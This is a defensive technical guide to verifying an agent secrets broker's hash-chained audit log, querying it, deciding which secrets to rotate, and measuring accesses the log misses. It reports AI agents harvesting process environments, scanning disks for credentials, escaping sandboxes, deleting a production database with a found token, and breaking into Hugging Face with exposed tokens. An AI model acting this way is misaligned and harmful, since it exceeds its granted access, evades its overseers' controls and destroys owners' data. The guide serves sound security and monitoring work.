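If `DB_PASSWORD` appears on a public website, its owner will search the log for the processes that received it. Before relying on the result, somebody has to check that the log is genuine and still contains its newest records.

### The verification procedure

A check that gets its key or its expected length from the log's own machine may pass even if somebody has replaced the whole log. The auditor should therefore work in this order:

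1. Get the log key and the latest anchor, with its record number and tag, from an independent place.
2. Copy the log to the machine that will check it, and use only the copy from then on.
3. Check the length and the numbering. The copy must reach at least the anchored record, and the numbers must rise by one without gaps.
4. Recompute every tag with the log key.
5. Compare the anchored record's tag with the tag in the anchor.
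6. Save the result, then query the same copy.

Suppose an auditor checks the broker's log at 14:12, using the checkpoint from 14:10. A useful report would look like this (the values are invented):

```
log            broker on build-02, copied 14:12:00
key            log-key-3, from the auditor's own store
requested      record 1 to the newest
found          records 1 to 1068
tags           1068 checked, 0 failed, 0 not checked
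anchor         checkpoint 88, record 1061, tag matches
not anchored   records 1062 to 1068
```

The report gives both the range requested and the range found, because a check can pass even when it covers less of the log than the auditor requested. In an example from AWS, a user asks CloudTrail to validate logs from 19:00 to 22:15, and the output shows results only for 19:24 to 21:24. By default, AWS prints details only for failures, so an auditor who wants to keep the result should request verbose output.

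A verifier should count the records it didn't check separately. Drupal's *Verifying integrity* describes an audit module for the Drupal website system. The module reports separately whether the records link together and whether their HMACs match. If it skipped some HMACs, for example because it couldn't read a key, it leaves the HMAC result empty instead of reporting a pass.

TYPO3's *Evidence collection*, part of nr-vault's documentation, recommends using the anchor with the highest record number, which isn't necessarily the last one in the file. It also recommends checking the anchor's age by hand, because nr-vault has no automated check for it. If anchors are due every ten minutes and the newest is six hours old, someone could have removed up to the last six hours of records and the log would still match the anchor.

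### How often, and on which machine

An incremental check starts from the last verified record and covers only newer ones. The NL Protocol draft recommends one every five minutes while the system is active, and a full check after a security incident. Drupal suggests an incremental check every hour and a full one every week. Bernstein suggests running its verifier every 15 minutes, since a day's records take only milliseconds to check, and alerting the person on call if the check fails.

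Incremental checks miss later changes to old records. If someone edits record 1042 after it was checked, a check that starts at record 1062 will still pass. Checks that cover only the newest records, such as Bernstein's startup check of the last 100 and nr-vault's health check of the last 1,000, have the same gap. A broker's log is small enough for a full check every night. An auditor should also run one before using the log as evidence.

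The verifier should run on a machine that the agent can't reach, preferably not the broker's. Someone who controls that machine could replace the verifier with a program that always reports success. The verifier also needs the log key and its own note of the last verified record, and both are safer on a separate machine.

A scheduled check can also stop running without anyone noticing, so the monitoring system should alert when a result is late. It helps if the result distinguishes a bad log from a broken verifier. According to Red Hat's *Return Values*, the company's AuditVerify tool returns 0 for a verified log, 1 for an error in the tool and 2 for invalid signatures.

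### How many sessions to expect

If each session has its own chain, the verifier also needs a separate list of sessions, such as the main chain described earlier. If that list runs from s-1 to s-20 but the log contains only 19 sessions, the check must fail.

Some verifiers don't check strictly enough where a chain begins. tsafe treats any record without a link to an earlier one as the start of a new session, so its verifier can't distinguish a real start from a record that has lost its link or a false record that never had one. Version 0.9.6 of omamori, a tool that blocks dangerous commands from AI agents, has a similar weakness. Its log verifier counts unchained records as "legacy" and skips them, so they don't cause a failure.

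Both tools do this because their logs may contain records from before the tools introduced chaining. A safer verifier stores the number of the first chained record in its own configuration and rejects any unlinked record after that. Each new session should begin with a tagged record that contains the session's number. The signed version of the syslog format by Kelsey and others is a precedent, as its signature blocks include a Reboot Session ID and a running block counter.

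### Why a query needs a verified copy

The commands that search a log often don't verify it. Bernstein's query command doesn't recompute HMACs, and its guide advises also running the verifier to find out whether the log is trustworthy. In secretctl, listing and verifying are separate commands too.

Querying a log without verifying it first can also miss records. In tsafe, the function that reads the log silently skips any line it can't parse, while the verifier treats such a line as tampering. If the delivery record for `deploy.sh` were damaged, a search would return one fewer result. Running the verifier first catches this, and querying the verified copy ensures that nothing changes between the two commands. Bernstein's command for exporting part of a log checks the chain before it writes the file.

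Careful reading can't replace checking the tags. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered one item in each of 115 records of agents' runs, keeping the changes subtle as a forger would, and asked people and language models whether the records were intact. By majority vote, groups of three people identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One model identified 85% of the altered records but also flagged 42% of the originals.

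nr-vault exports only 50 records unless the user raises the limit, so an investigator should compare the number of exported records with the number of matches. The export should include the record numbers and tags. TYPO3 recommends keeping the export with the verification result from the same session.

### Ten records and the questions they answer

The broker wrote these records on 1 December. In session s-19 an agent deployed the web application, and in s-20 a second agent cleared the cache of a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of the site's files. A trusted recorder in the kernel reports inherited secrets to the broker, which adds these reports to the same chain.

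```
1038  14:01:10  s-19  decide    denied   db_admin        rule=no-admin
1039  14:01:42  s-19  decide    granted  db_password v7
1040  14:01:42  s-19  deliver   failed   db_password v7  program_missing
1041  14:03:06  s-19  decide    granted  db_password v7
1042  14:03:07  s-19  deliver   started  db_password v7  4312 deploy.sh
1043  14:03:08  s-19  exposure  present  db_password v7  4313 psql
1044  14:03:09  s-19  exposure  present  db_password v7  4314 helper
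1045  14:06:30  s-20  decide    granted  cdn_token v3
1046  14:06:31  s-20  deliver   started  cdn_token v3    4377 purge.sh

expires=15:06:31
1047  14:08:00  -     rotate    stored   db_password v8
```

The log's other records concern other agents and secrets. For each question, the log supports one answer but not the stronger one beside it:

| Question | Supported answer | Stronger answer that the log doesn't support |
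|---|---|---|
| Which secrets did the agent in s-19 receive? | None directly. A script it requested received version 7 of the database password. | The agent never saw the password. |
| Which processes received the database password? | The broker delivered it to 4312, and 4313 and 4314 inherited it. | No other process had it. |
| What did the broker deny? | One request for the administrator's password, at 14:01. | The agent never obtained that password. |
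| What was still valid at 14:10? | The CDN token hadn't reached its expiry time, and no record shows that version 7 of the database password had stopped working. | Version 7 stopped working at 14:08. |
| Which secrets need replacing if an intruder controlled the agents' account from 14:05 to 14:10? | The database password and the CDN token. | Nothing else needs replacing. |

To answer the first question, the investigator should search for deliveries and exposures, not grants. Session s-19 has two grants for the database password, but the first attempt failed before any process received it. `deploy.sh` might have printed the password in output that went back to the agent, but these records don't include that output.

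For the second question, the investigator has to follow the delivery's ID from process 4312 to the exposure records for `psql` and the helper.

In the NL Protocol draft's examples of denied and blocked requests, `secrets_used` is empty and the requested secret appears only in `target`. An investigator who wants to find both successful and refused requests for a secret therefore has to search both fields.

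The question about validity is the hardest to answer because validity depends on the service that accepts the secret. Record 1047 shows that the broker stored a new database password, but not that the database had stopped accepting the old one. Even after the database changes the password, a connection that `psql` opened earlier can stay open. A service may also deliberately keep an old secret working. LangWatch, which issues API keys for language models, accepts the old secret for 24 hours after a rotation to give callers time to switch. During that period, LangWatch can't determine from a request which of the two secrets the caller used.

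secretctl can store an expiry date with a secret, but that date doesn't make a service reject the secret. To confirm that an old value no longer works, the owner needs the service's own record of the change or a failed login attempt with that value.

A single record can disprove a claim, but proving one usually takes much more evidence. Record 1042 would contradict a company's claim that no process in s-19 received the database password. But the absence of a delivery record wouldn't prove a claim that the agent never obtained the administrator's password. Zhao calls a claim supported only if there is evidence that every relevant action left a record and complied with the policy. A claim that is neither supported nor contradicted by a record is undecidable. Zhao recommends setting the policy, the period, the required records and the decision rule before looking at any evidence, so that nobody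 can adjust the claim to fit the log.

### Choosing which secrets to replace

In the example with the intruder, a search for deliveries between 14:05 and 14:10 finds only the CDN token. But the helper inherited the database password at 14:03, and no record shows that it had exited by 14:05. The intruder could have obtained the password from it. An owner should therefore replace a secret if all of these are true, or if the log can't rule them out:

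- A process received or inherited the secret before the compromise ended.
- That process, or a place where it left the value, still held the secret after the compromise began.
- The value still worked after the compromise began.

The database password and the CDN token meet all three conditions. The token needs replacing even though it expires at 15:06, because the intruder could use it until then. Version 8 of the database password can stay if the intruder reached only the agents' account, since the log shows no delivery of that version. The denied request for the administrator's password doesn't by itself put that password on the list. But TYPO3's *Incident response* treats denials around the time of an incident as possible reconnaissance, and they may be a reason to examine a longer period.

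If the intruder reached the broker's machine, the owner can't narrow the list in this way. TYPO3 advises replacing every secret and the master key if the machine running the vault's software was compromised, because the intruder could have reached the master key. If the intruder had the log key, the owner can still use the records from that period to add secrets to the list, but can't safely use them to remove any.

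HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* recommends replacing a leaked secret immediately, whereas TYPO3 puts preserving the log first. Copying a small log takes seconds, so the owner can save the log and its anchor first, then replace the secrets that are obviously exposed, and then do the slower analysis.

The owner has to replace the secret at the service first, by changing the password in the database or revoking the token at the CDN, and then store the new value in the broker. If only the broker's copy changes, the intruder can still log in with the old secret.

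### When a check fails

Suppose the check at 14:12 had reported a tag mismatch at record 1042 and nothing else. The key must be right, because it works for the other 1,067 records. No record number is missing, and record 1043 still matches its tag when the verifier uses the stored tag of record 1042. Record 1042 also fails when the verifier tries the tag of record 1040 as the previous tag, so this isn't a fork. Someone without the key probably edited record 1042.

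Other faults leave different signs:

| What the verifier finds | Likely cause | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| One record fails, and the numbering is intact | Somebody edited the record | A manual correction or faulty storage |
| A number is missing, and the next record fails | Somebody deleted a record | A partial restore from a backup |
| The log ends before the anchored record | Somebody removed the newest records | A restore to an earlier time |
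| The last line is incomplete and unreadable | The program stopped while writing | A crash at that time |
| Every record fails, or every one after a certain point | The verifier has the wrong key | A key change, or a key and log from different backups |
| Two records match the same earlier tag | The chain forked | Two programs writing at once |
| Every tag matches, but the anchor doesn't | Someone with the key rewrote the log | A copied or restored database |

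An incomplete line in the middle of the file is harder to explain than one at the end. A crash may have left it there before the program resumed writing, but then there should be a restart record next to it. The count of unreadable lines is worth checking even if the rest of the log passes, because if the newest record in an omamori log is damaged, the verification function adds one to that count and reports no break. The anchor or a copy stored elsewhere may show whether a complete record was once there.

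Rotation tools that copy a log and then empty the original can also break the chain. Bernstein keeps the previous tag in memory, so the chain is inconsistent after a restart.

Verifiers also differ in how much of the log they check after a fault. Kodathala's gateway stops at the first break and reports whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or an altered record. NL Protocol's procedure stops there too. Drupal continues and lists every broken range, which is better for an investigation because someone may explain the first break and overlook a second.

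### Preserving and comparing the evidence

Bernstein's guide sets out the response to a broken chain. For the broker, it comes to these steps:

1. Freeze the log. Don't delete anything or restart the program yet.
2. Save a read-only copy of the whole log, not just the records that failed.
3. Run the verifier and save its complete output and exit code.
4. Compare the suspect records with a mirrored copy on another system.
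5. Seal the broken log by storing a hash of its files, so that any later change to the evidence is detectable.
6. Record the incident and start a new chain, leaving the old tags as they are.

TYPO3 also warns against publishing a new anchor during the investigation, because this can overwrite the old anchor that contradicts the log.

In the example, the mirror might have `process=4312` in record 1042 where the broker's log has `process=4310`. Comparing the two identifies the changed field and recovers the original value. A record that appears only in the mirror has been lost from the log. If a record appears only in the log, the cause is less clear, because a mirror can miss records when the network fails. Bernstein retries failed transfers and counts those it gives up on, so an investigator should check that count first.

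A mirror is most useful if it stores each log line unchanged. The sample message that Bernstein sends to other systems includes a record's HMAC but omits the previous record's HMAC and writes the time in another format. The message is enough to spot an edited field, but nobody could recompute the HMAC from it alone.

Anchors help locate the change, especially if someone with the key rewrote the log. If the 14:00 anchor matches and the 14:10 anchor doesn't, the first altered record lies between the two. To find out when the alteration happened, which could have been hours later, the investigator needs the times of the last full check that passed and the first that failed.

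A mirror copies what the broker wrote, so it can't correct a record that was false from the start. A second program that keeps its own log can help detect such records. Dai and colleagues made an agent program write 28 false records, and the program's own hash chain verified every time. They also compared agents' records with a separate log of the traffic between agent and model. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison identified 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 unaltered ones.

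### Who may query the log

The NL Protocol draft lets human administrators query every record within their organization. Its ban on agents querying their own records is too narrow, because an agent could ask another agent to look them up. A broker should refuse all log queries from agents that use secrets. If investigators want help from a language model, they can give a separate agent the verified copy of the log, but not the log key or access to the broker.

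The draft also requires a record of each query. A series of searches for one customer's password may indicate an investigation or somebody looking for a target, so the record should name the person who searched. TYPO3 recommends setting up a named incident-response account with the right permissions before anything goes wrong. nr-vault blocks its commands for accounts without those permissions and does not log the refusal.

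Bernstein's *DSSE / in-toto envelope on the audit bundle* describes a digitally signed export that outside auditors can check without the log key. The export may include names and network addresses, so it should contain only the records the auditor needs.

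## Accesses the log does not show

A log can pass every check in the verification procedure and still lack the access that caused a leak. Coverage is the share of real accesses that pass through the point where the broker records them:

```
coverage = accesses through the recording point / all accesses
```

The broker can count only the accesses that go through it. An access that bypasses it leaves no record, no gap in the log's numbering and no broken HMAC tag, so estimating what share of accesses the log captures requires a second source of evidence.

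Accesses can bypass the log in two ways. A process may get a secret without going through the broker. For example, if an agent finds `DB_PASSWORD` in an old `.env` file and uses it to log in to the database, the broker logs nothing. A process may also get a secret from the broker and then use it, copy it or pass it on without creating another log entry.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) measures the coverage of programs that check an agent's actions against a policy. These programs can check and record only the actions that reach them, so the results are also relevant to logs. The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a tool server, a new process, a direct network connection or a job for the system's scheduler. It also defines eight arrangements of controls, ranging from no controls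 to a control in the kernel.

Each test went as follows:

1. Start the agent program and the control, and send an action that the policy must deny. Continue only if the control blocks it and the denial appears in its records.
2. Replay a fixed list of 15 actions. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. Record what actually happens with a separate sensor in the kernel.
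4. Compare the two sets of records, and classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

Three of the arrangements show how much depends on where the control is:

| Control | Actions it checked | Actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool calls | HTTP tool calls only | All the others |
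| The agent program's own permission checks plus a gateway | All 7 tool calls | 8, including file writes, new processes and credential access |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 7, of which it allowed 6 and denied 1 | All 7 tool calls and 1 network message |

The last two controls each checked 7 of the 15 actions, with no overlap, so together they would have covered 14, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. Adding more controls outside the kernel helps less. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths, including scheduled jobs and processes that keep running after the tool call ends, bypass every control outside the kernel.

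The figure of seven out of 15 comes from a test list and does not measure an agent's ordinary work. The list covers only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analyzing the designs. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) also says that guardscope tests whether a control is on an action's path, but not whether controls on different paths would make the same decision. ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions, so an owner who relies on a kernel recorder should check that it still works after every system update.

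An owner can use the same method on a small scale with a test script that reads a dummy secret through the broker, from a file, from an inherited environment variable and from a scheduled job. The owner then checks the logs for each access and records any that are missing in a list of known gaps. HOL's *Non-coverage contract* is a public example of such a list for a tool that guards coding agents. According to one entry, background sessions of Claude Code without an active terminal don't trigger the tool's hooks.

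### What Claude Code opened during a small task

On Linux, a process can usually read the environment of other processes under the same account. grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads. 256 Succeeded. Codex* describes a March 2026 test of this. The company, which sells a monitoring product for coding agents, asked both Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex 0.113.0 to add input checks to the same function of a small web service, then recorded which files each agent and its child processes opened.

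Claude Code tried to open the environment data of 752 processes and succeeded with 256. In a second run, it tried 756 and succeeded with 254. Codex made no attempts. The 256 processes included 56 belonging to a web browser, 27 terminal sessions and three belonging to the program that manages the desktop's stored passwords. That program's environment contains the address for contacting it, not the passwords.

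According to grith, this isn't malicious, and Claude Code does it at startup to pick up the shell's variables. That explanation is doubtful, because a program started from a shell already inherits the shell's exported variables. Claude Code also opened the status and command line of the running processes, which would fit a routine that lists processes. The trace isn't enough to determine the purpose. It recorded which files Claude Code opened but not its reads from them, so it also doesn't show how much Claude Code read or whether any of it reached the model.

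The result applies to one version, and current versions may behave differently. grith published the test project and its scripts, so an owner can repeat the test on an installed version. grith's later comparison, *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, found that Codex started seven login shells per session and Claude Code started none. A login shell loads the user's profile, including any API keys the user has put there.

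The broker's log does not show when one process reads another's environment from outside. Suppose `deploy.sh` ran as process 4312 under the developer's account, with `DB_PASSWORD` in its environment. The log would list process 4312 and the two child processes that inherited the password. It would not list an agent process that read 4312's environment, because that process neither received the password from the broker nor descended from a process that did. Without separate accounts, an investigator has to assume that any process under the developer's account may have read the password.

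### Agents that search for credentials

The zero for Codex doesn't hold in every session. grith's *Wait* describes one in which Codex was investigating a network bug in a single project, with its own sandbox and approval prompts switched off. For four and a half minutes, code in Codex's process tree tried to read files and directories across the whole disk. grith logged 2,090 such operations, some in the directories for cloud keys, SSH keys and the secrets of an unrelated project. It held 11 attempts to access real credential stores for approval, and none went through.

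All 707 directories in that log had a word such as "secret" or "token" in their paths. This is weaker evidence of a search for secrets than it seems, because grith logs only operations that its filters flag. Most of the hits were harmless files with "token" in their names. grith traced the reads to Codex's process tree but did not establish why they happened. A hidden instruction in something Codex had read or a compromised add-on could have caused them.

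grith's log also had a gap of its own. The code ran inside Codex without starting a new process, so no record showed what had begun the reads. A kernel recorder that logs only new processes would have missed the episode entirely.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that earlier versions of the model deliberately used low-level process data in a number of cases to search for credentials, get around sandboxing and gain more permissions. In several cases, it adds, the model reached resources Anthropic had intentionally withheld, including credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic also states that it saw no clear cases of the final version covering up wrongdoing, but that statement isn't about credential searches. Its risk assessment describes the model as willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

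If a broker had supplied those credentials, its log would have recorded their delivery to the intended programs but not the model's own access. The source control server's log would have recorded the model's later use of a source control credential under the legitimate program's identity.

### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and hosted its database with a provider called Railway. In April 2026, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and it found a token to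 do it with in an unrelated part of the company's files. Crane reports that the company had created that token for managing internet domains.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent sent one authenticated request, and Railway's API carried it out immediately, as it would have for a deployment script. Railway later recovered the data.

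PocketOS's token was in a file, so a broker's log would have contained nothing about it. If a broker had supplied the token for a domain change, the log would have shown that delivery but not the deletion. A proxy would have recorded the deletion request if it held the only copy of the token. Railway received a valid token and a valid command, and neither indicated that anything was wrong.

### Credentials from a public dataset

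The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began with credentials that other people had exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset on July 10. It confirmed that the tokens allowed changes on the platform and shared them with other agents. The agents then used exposed tokens and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they collected more credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the agents had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services.

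Several kinds of credential were involved, and a broker's log would have been useful for only some of them:

| Credential | What a broker's log would have shown |
|---|---|
| Users' tokens from the public dataset | Nothing at OpenAI, and at most an old delivery to the token's owner |
| A shared credential for OpenAI's internal package server | Deliveries to many workloads, but not which agent made a given request |
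| Hugging Face's production credentials | Deliveries to Hugging Face's own programs, but not the copying |
| Administrator tokens that agents made with a stolen signing key | Nothing, because no broker issued them |

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at another service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so both companies were probably looking at the same intrusion. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face had used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched.

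A broker can make such matches easier by recording the ID that a provider assigns to each token. Unlike the token's value, this ID doesn't give access to anything, so two companies can safely compare it.

### Reducing access outside the broker

The owner can start by searching every file, shell profile and settings directory that the agent can read. For each secret found, the owner should create a new value, store it in the broker, and revoke the old value at the service. Deleting the file isn't enough, because copies may remain in backups or in a repository's history. This search could have found the PocketOS token, but it can't remove other people's tokens from public datasets, and it may miss a password that looks like ordinary text.

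Some tools also open credential files by themselves. In grith's March test, both agents ran npm, a package manager, which opened a file containing a registry token even though the task didn't involve publishing a package. If the agent has its own account, npm finds that account's settings instead, which needn't contain a token.

Separate accounts also keep the agent from reading the environments of the developer's programs. A container similarly separates the agent from the rest of the machine, but it does not separate the processes inside it from each other. GitHub's *[isolation] [ENV-ISOLATION] Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material* reports a test in which processes running as the same user in an agent's container could read each other's environments, including variables that looked like tokens. A program that needs a secret should therefore run in a different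 container from the agent, or at least under a different account.

Isolation can also fail through a service that both sides can reach. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through flaws in the package server they used to install software. OpenAI then removed the server's shared credential from new workloads. That wasn't enough, so it cut the research sandboxes off from the server.

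Narrow permissions limit the damage from unlogged accesses. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, a project or a single environment. A token limited to the staging environment couldn't have deleted the production volume. Since the incident, Railway has also delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

Copies of short-lived credentials stop working once the credentials expire. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. However, an agent can do a lot before a token expires. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Expiry also doesn't help if an intruder has the key that signs the tokens, because the intruder can make new ones until the owner replaces the key.

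### Five uses and three deliveries

The owner can look for missing accesses by comparing the broker's log with the log of the service that accepts the secret. Suppose that a hosting provider logs five uses of a token on a day when the broker recorded three deliveries (the values are invented):

```
broker    1101  09:00:05  host_token v4 to 5120 deploy.sh
broker    1118  11:30:12  host_token v4 to 5207 deploy.sh
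broker    1140  15:45:40  host_token v4 to 5391 deploy.sh

provider  A     09:00:09  build-02         start deployment
provider  B     09:00:41  build-02         read deployment status
provider  C     11:30:15  build-02         start deployment
provider  D     13:12:50  build-02         read project settings
provider  E     14:20:33  unknown address  list projects
```

Five uses for three deliveries aren't suspicious in themselves, since one delivery can lead to any number of uses, so the owner has to match individual records. Uses A and B fit the first delivery, because `deploy.sh` started a deployment and then checked its status. Use C fits the second. The third delivery has no use after it, perhaps because the script stopped early or the provider's record is late. The process may also have saved the token, so the owner should keep watching for a later use.

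That leaves D and E, which have several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Innocent or worrying | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A process from an earlier delivery was still running | Usually innocent | Which process on build-02 connected to the provider at that time |
| A developer or another system has its own copy of the token | Innocent, but the copy is outside the broker | Other places where the company stores the token |
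| The request went through a company VPN or proxy | Innocent | The owner of the unknown address |
| The clocks disagree | Innocent | An event that appears in both logs |
| The broker released the token without a record, or a crash destroyed the record | Innocent, but a fault | The broker's settings and restart records |
| Somebody deleted a delivery record | Worrying | The tags, the numbering and the latest anchor |
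| An agent took the token from a file or another process | Worrying | Kernel records of opened files |
| Somebody outside the company has the token | Worrying | Other requests from the same address |

Suppose the broker's log passes verification and the kernel records for build-02 show that process 5122 made the connection at 13:12:50. `deploy.sh` had started that process as a helper at 09:00, so D traces back to the first delivery. The owner should still ask why the helper needed the project settings four hours later.

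For E, build-02 has no matching connection, and the address doesn't belong to the company. The owner should replace the token immediately, before looking for the full explanation, and then search the provider's log for everything else from that address.

Four of the five uses can now be traced to a delivery, which suggests 80% coverage for one token on one day, counting only uses that the provider logged. A stolen copy of the token that nobody has used yet doesn't appear in either log.

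Equal totals wouldn't have proved that the logs agreed. If the provider had recorded only A, C and E, the totals would have matched at three uses and three deliveries, but E would still have needed an explanation. Retries can also distort the totals, and so can two programs recording the same call, as happened in Shaw's tests.

The comparison works best if each agent has its own token and the broker records the provider's ID for that token. Some secrets never reach a provider. For example, using a private key to decrypt a file on the same machine leaves no record elsewhere.

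Kernel records can fill part of this gap by showing which process opened the key file, but some kernel recorders don't cover the io_uring interface. In grith's later comparison, Codex tried to set up io_uring nine times per session, and grith blocked every attempt. An owner whose recorder doesn't cover io_uring can also disable it for agents.

Comparing the log with the provider's records also comes too late to prevent damage. In the PocketOS case, it would have revealed only afterward that the deletion used a token no broker had delivered. An automatic comparison every few minutes would shorten the delay if the provider makes its records available that quickly.

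### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret looks real but has no legitimate use, so any access to it is a reason to investigate. *arca* (2026), a command-line secret store for AI agents, can create decoys formatted like Amazon Web Services or Stripe keys. If an agent obtains a decoy through arca, it logs a signed alert with the secret's name and the agent's name and session. arca reads the agent's identity from environment variables, so the identity is declared but unverified.

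An arca decoy can reveal an agent that requests every secret it can get, but not one that never contacts arca. To detect the kind of search that grith described, the owner has to put decoys in ordinary files and have a kernel recorder raise an alert when a process opens one. To detect stolen copies, the owner can get a token with no permissions from a provider that reports attempts to use it, and leave it where a real one might be. This works even if the thief uses the token from another machine.

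Decoys can also cause false alarms. A backup program opens every file, and a command that loads all of a store's secrets may load the decoys too. The owner can exempt the backup program by name and require each command to list the secrets it needs, for example with arca's `exec --only`. Listing them also reduces the number of real secrets each command receives.

An alert from a decoy is strong evidence that something accessed a secret it had no reason to touch. Having no alerts is much weaker evidence that nothing did, because an agent that finds a real token first, as in the PocketOS case, has no reason to try a decoy. The list of decoys should be stored where agents can't read it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems, along with more sensors on individual machines and automatic tests of whether its controls still work.
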